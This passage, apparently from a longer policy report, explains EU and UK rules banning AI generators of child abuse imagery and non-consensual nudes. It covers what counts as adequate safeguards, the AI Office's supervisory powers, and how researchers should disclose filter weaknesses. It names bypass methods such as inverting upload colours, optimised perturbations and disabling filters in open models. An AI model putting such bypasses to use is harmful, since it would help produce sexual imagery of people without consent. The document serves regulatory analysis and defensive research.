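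The new offence has its own defences for people preventing or investigating crime, the intelligence services, and anyone assisting the communications regulator Ofcom with its online safety work. An independent academic might argue that studying such a generator helps prevent crime, but would have to prove it in court. The government doesn't appear to have announced any authorised testers.

The European Union leaves more to its member states. Its ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, which took effect in December 2026, makes an exception where national law provides a "without right" defence for people who had a lawful reason. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lists legitimate red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) among the activities this defence can cover. The same test may therefore be lawful in one member state but not in another.

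### The EU ban and the adequacy of safeguards

The same regulation bans AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. It amends the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) confirms that both bans have applied since 2 December 2026.

The ban covers any system intended for undressing people in photographs without their consent, regardless of the quality of its filters. It covers a general image generator only if both producing the forbidden images is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that doesn't require significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

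The preamble's list of possible safeguards includes filters, cleaning the training data, and teaching a model to refuse. Safeguards count as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the forbidden images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood. A vendor therefore can't defend a weak filter merely by pointing out that its competitors' filters are equally weak. Providers must also consider foreseeable ways to bypass the safeguards without significant technical modification.

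Inverting the colours of an upload doesn't modify the AI system, and a vendor would struggle to call it unforeseeable after Alecci and colleagues' study. A perturbation prepared on stand-in models doesn't modify the system either, but it takes more skill, and lawyers could argue about whether it is foreseeable. They could also argue about open models. Someone who downloads a generator and its filter may be able to switch the filter off with a small change to the code, and the regulation doesn't specify whether such a change is "significant".

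The regulation also sets no maximum bypass rate, and most published rates would not show whether a product complies. White Circle tested requests for female nudity in general, while the ban covers identifiable people. In the ETH Zurich study, image generators refused to edit explicit pictures but edited altered versions of them. The regulation does not treat an edit as a forbidden manipulation if it neither increases the exposure of intimate parts nor changes the nature of a sexual act, so changing only the background of an existing nude would not count.

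A more relevant test would use clothed photographs of adult volunteers and measure how often a generator undressed them when the request gave no sign of consent. The generator's safeguards should then work as they would for a stranger's photograph. The volunteers' consent would keep the tester from violating the ban, which has no separate exception for testing intimate images. The tester would still have to follow privacy law and delete the results.

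### Who judges a vendor's safeguards

The European Commission's AI Office alone supervises systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or group developed both. It also supervises systems within the largest online platforms and search engines. ChatGPT's and Gemini's image generators appear to fall under the AI Office, while national authorities supervise most apps that small companies build on someone else's model.

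In these cases the European Union gives the AI Office access that no outside researcher has. The Office can order a company to provide access to its AI systems, explain them, and keep relevant data. It can also inspect the company's premises and appoint independent experts and auditors. It can use its powers on its own initiative or after a complaint, in some cases before it opens a formal investigation.

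The AI Office could use these powers to answer questions that outsiders can't. With access to each component, it could run a vendor's old and new filters on the same pictures to find out whether a higher bypass rate came from the filter or the generator. It could also compare several vendors' filters under the same conditions to help it decide what the state of the art is. The regulation permits such tests but doesn't require them, and a vendor can end a case by offering commitments that the AI Office makes binding.

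The public may not see the evidence from an investigation. The AI Office must publish its decisions on violations and binding commitments, including the company's name and the main content of the decision, but it must consider the company's interest in confidentiality. Information from an investigation may be used only to enforce the AI Act. A customer may therefore learn that a filter was inadequate without learning which pictures it missed.

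Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Individuals and organisations can submit complaints or go directly to court. The Commission's guidelines on applying the bans are still a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027.

A small developer that builds an image app and buys its filter from Amazon is responsible for the app's safeguards but can test the filter only from outside. The ban doesn't apply to Amazon's filter itself, because the filter classifies pictures and doesn't generate anything. The AI Act requires suppliers of components for high-risk AI systems to agree in writing on technical access, but an image-editing app isn't normally considered high-risk.

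The ban also gives vendors a reason to block too much. They risk a fine if their product makes a forbidden image, but not if it refuses an underwear seller's photographs. According to the preamble, the ban doesn't cover virtual clothes-fitting apps that expose no intimate parts, but vendors don't have to offer them. A regulator that measures false alarms along with bypasses would at least know when a vendor had reduced one by increasing the other.

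EDRi, a network of European digital-rights groups, accepts in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the bans are meant to address real harms, but criticises lawmakers for rushing them and bypassing the AI Act's existing review process. It also objects that companies may still export AI systems that are banned in the EU.

### When to publish a weakness

Researchers who find a way past a filter must decide whom to tell and when. Publishing immediately lets attackers use the method before the vendor responds. But if researchers tell only the vendor, it may do nothing, and customers will keep relying on a filter they would otherwise have supplemented or replaced.

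Security researchers often give a vendor a fixed period, such as 90 days, to repair a fault before they publish it. This works well for software faults that one update can repair, but a filter's weakness may have no complete repair. Retraining might, for example, reduce the success rate of noisy pictures from 45% to 20%. With a fixed date, the researchers don't have to decide whether 20% is low enough to publish.

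Delay and secrecy help more with some attack methods than others. Anyone who hears that colour inversion works can use it, so leaving out the technical details protects nobody. For an optimised perturbation, researchers can report the success rate but withhold the code and the altered pictures, which will at least slow down less skilled attackers. Other researchers then can't fully check the result unless the authors share the material privately with a few of them.

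Publication can help defenders before the vendor acts. A website that uses Rekognition can't retrain Amazon's filter, but once it knows about inversion it can submit an inverted copy of each upload as a second check. A private report to Amazon would not have told the website about inversion.

As far as the 2019 study of cloud detectors shows, the vendors only acknowledged the researchers' reports. A vendor can make a report much more useful by telling the researchers which version it tested, whether it reproduced the failure, and the date of any change. Researchers could then repeat the attack and publish the original and repeat results.

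The new EU rules give private reports more weight. For a general image generator, adequate safeguards include measures to correct "observed or reported misuse", and the preamble extends this to methods of bypassing the safeguards. If a researcher shows a vendor how to make its generator undress people and the vendor does nothing, the dated report could become evidence against the vendor. The researcher could also complain to the AI Office, which could investigate without publishing the method.
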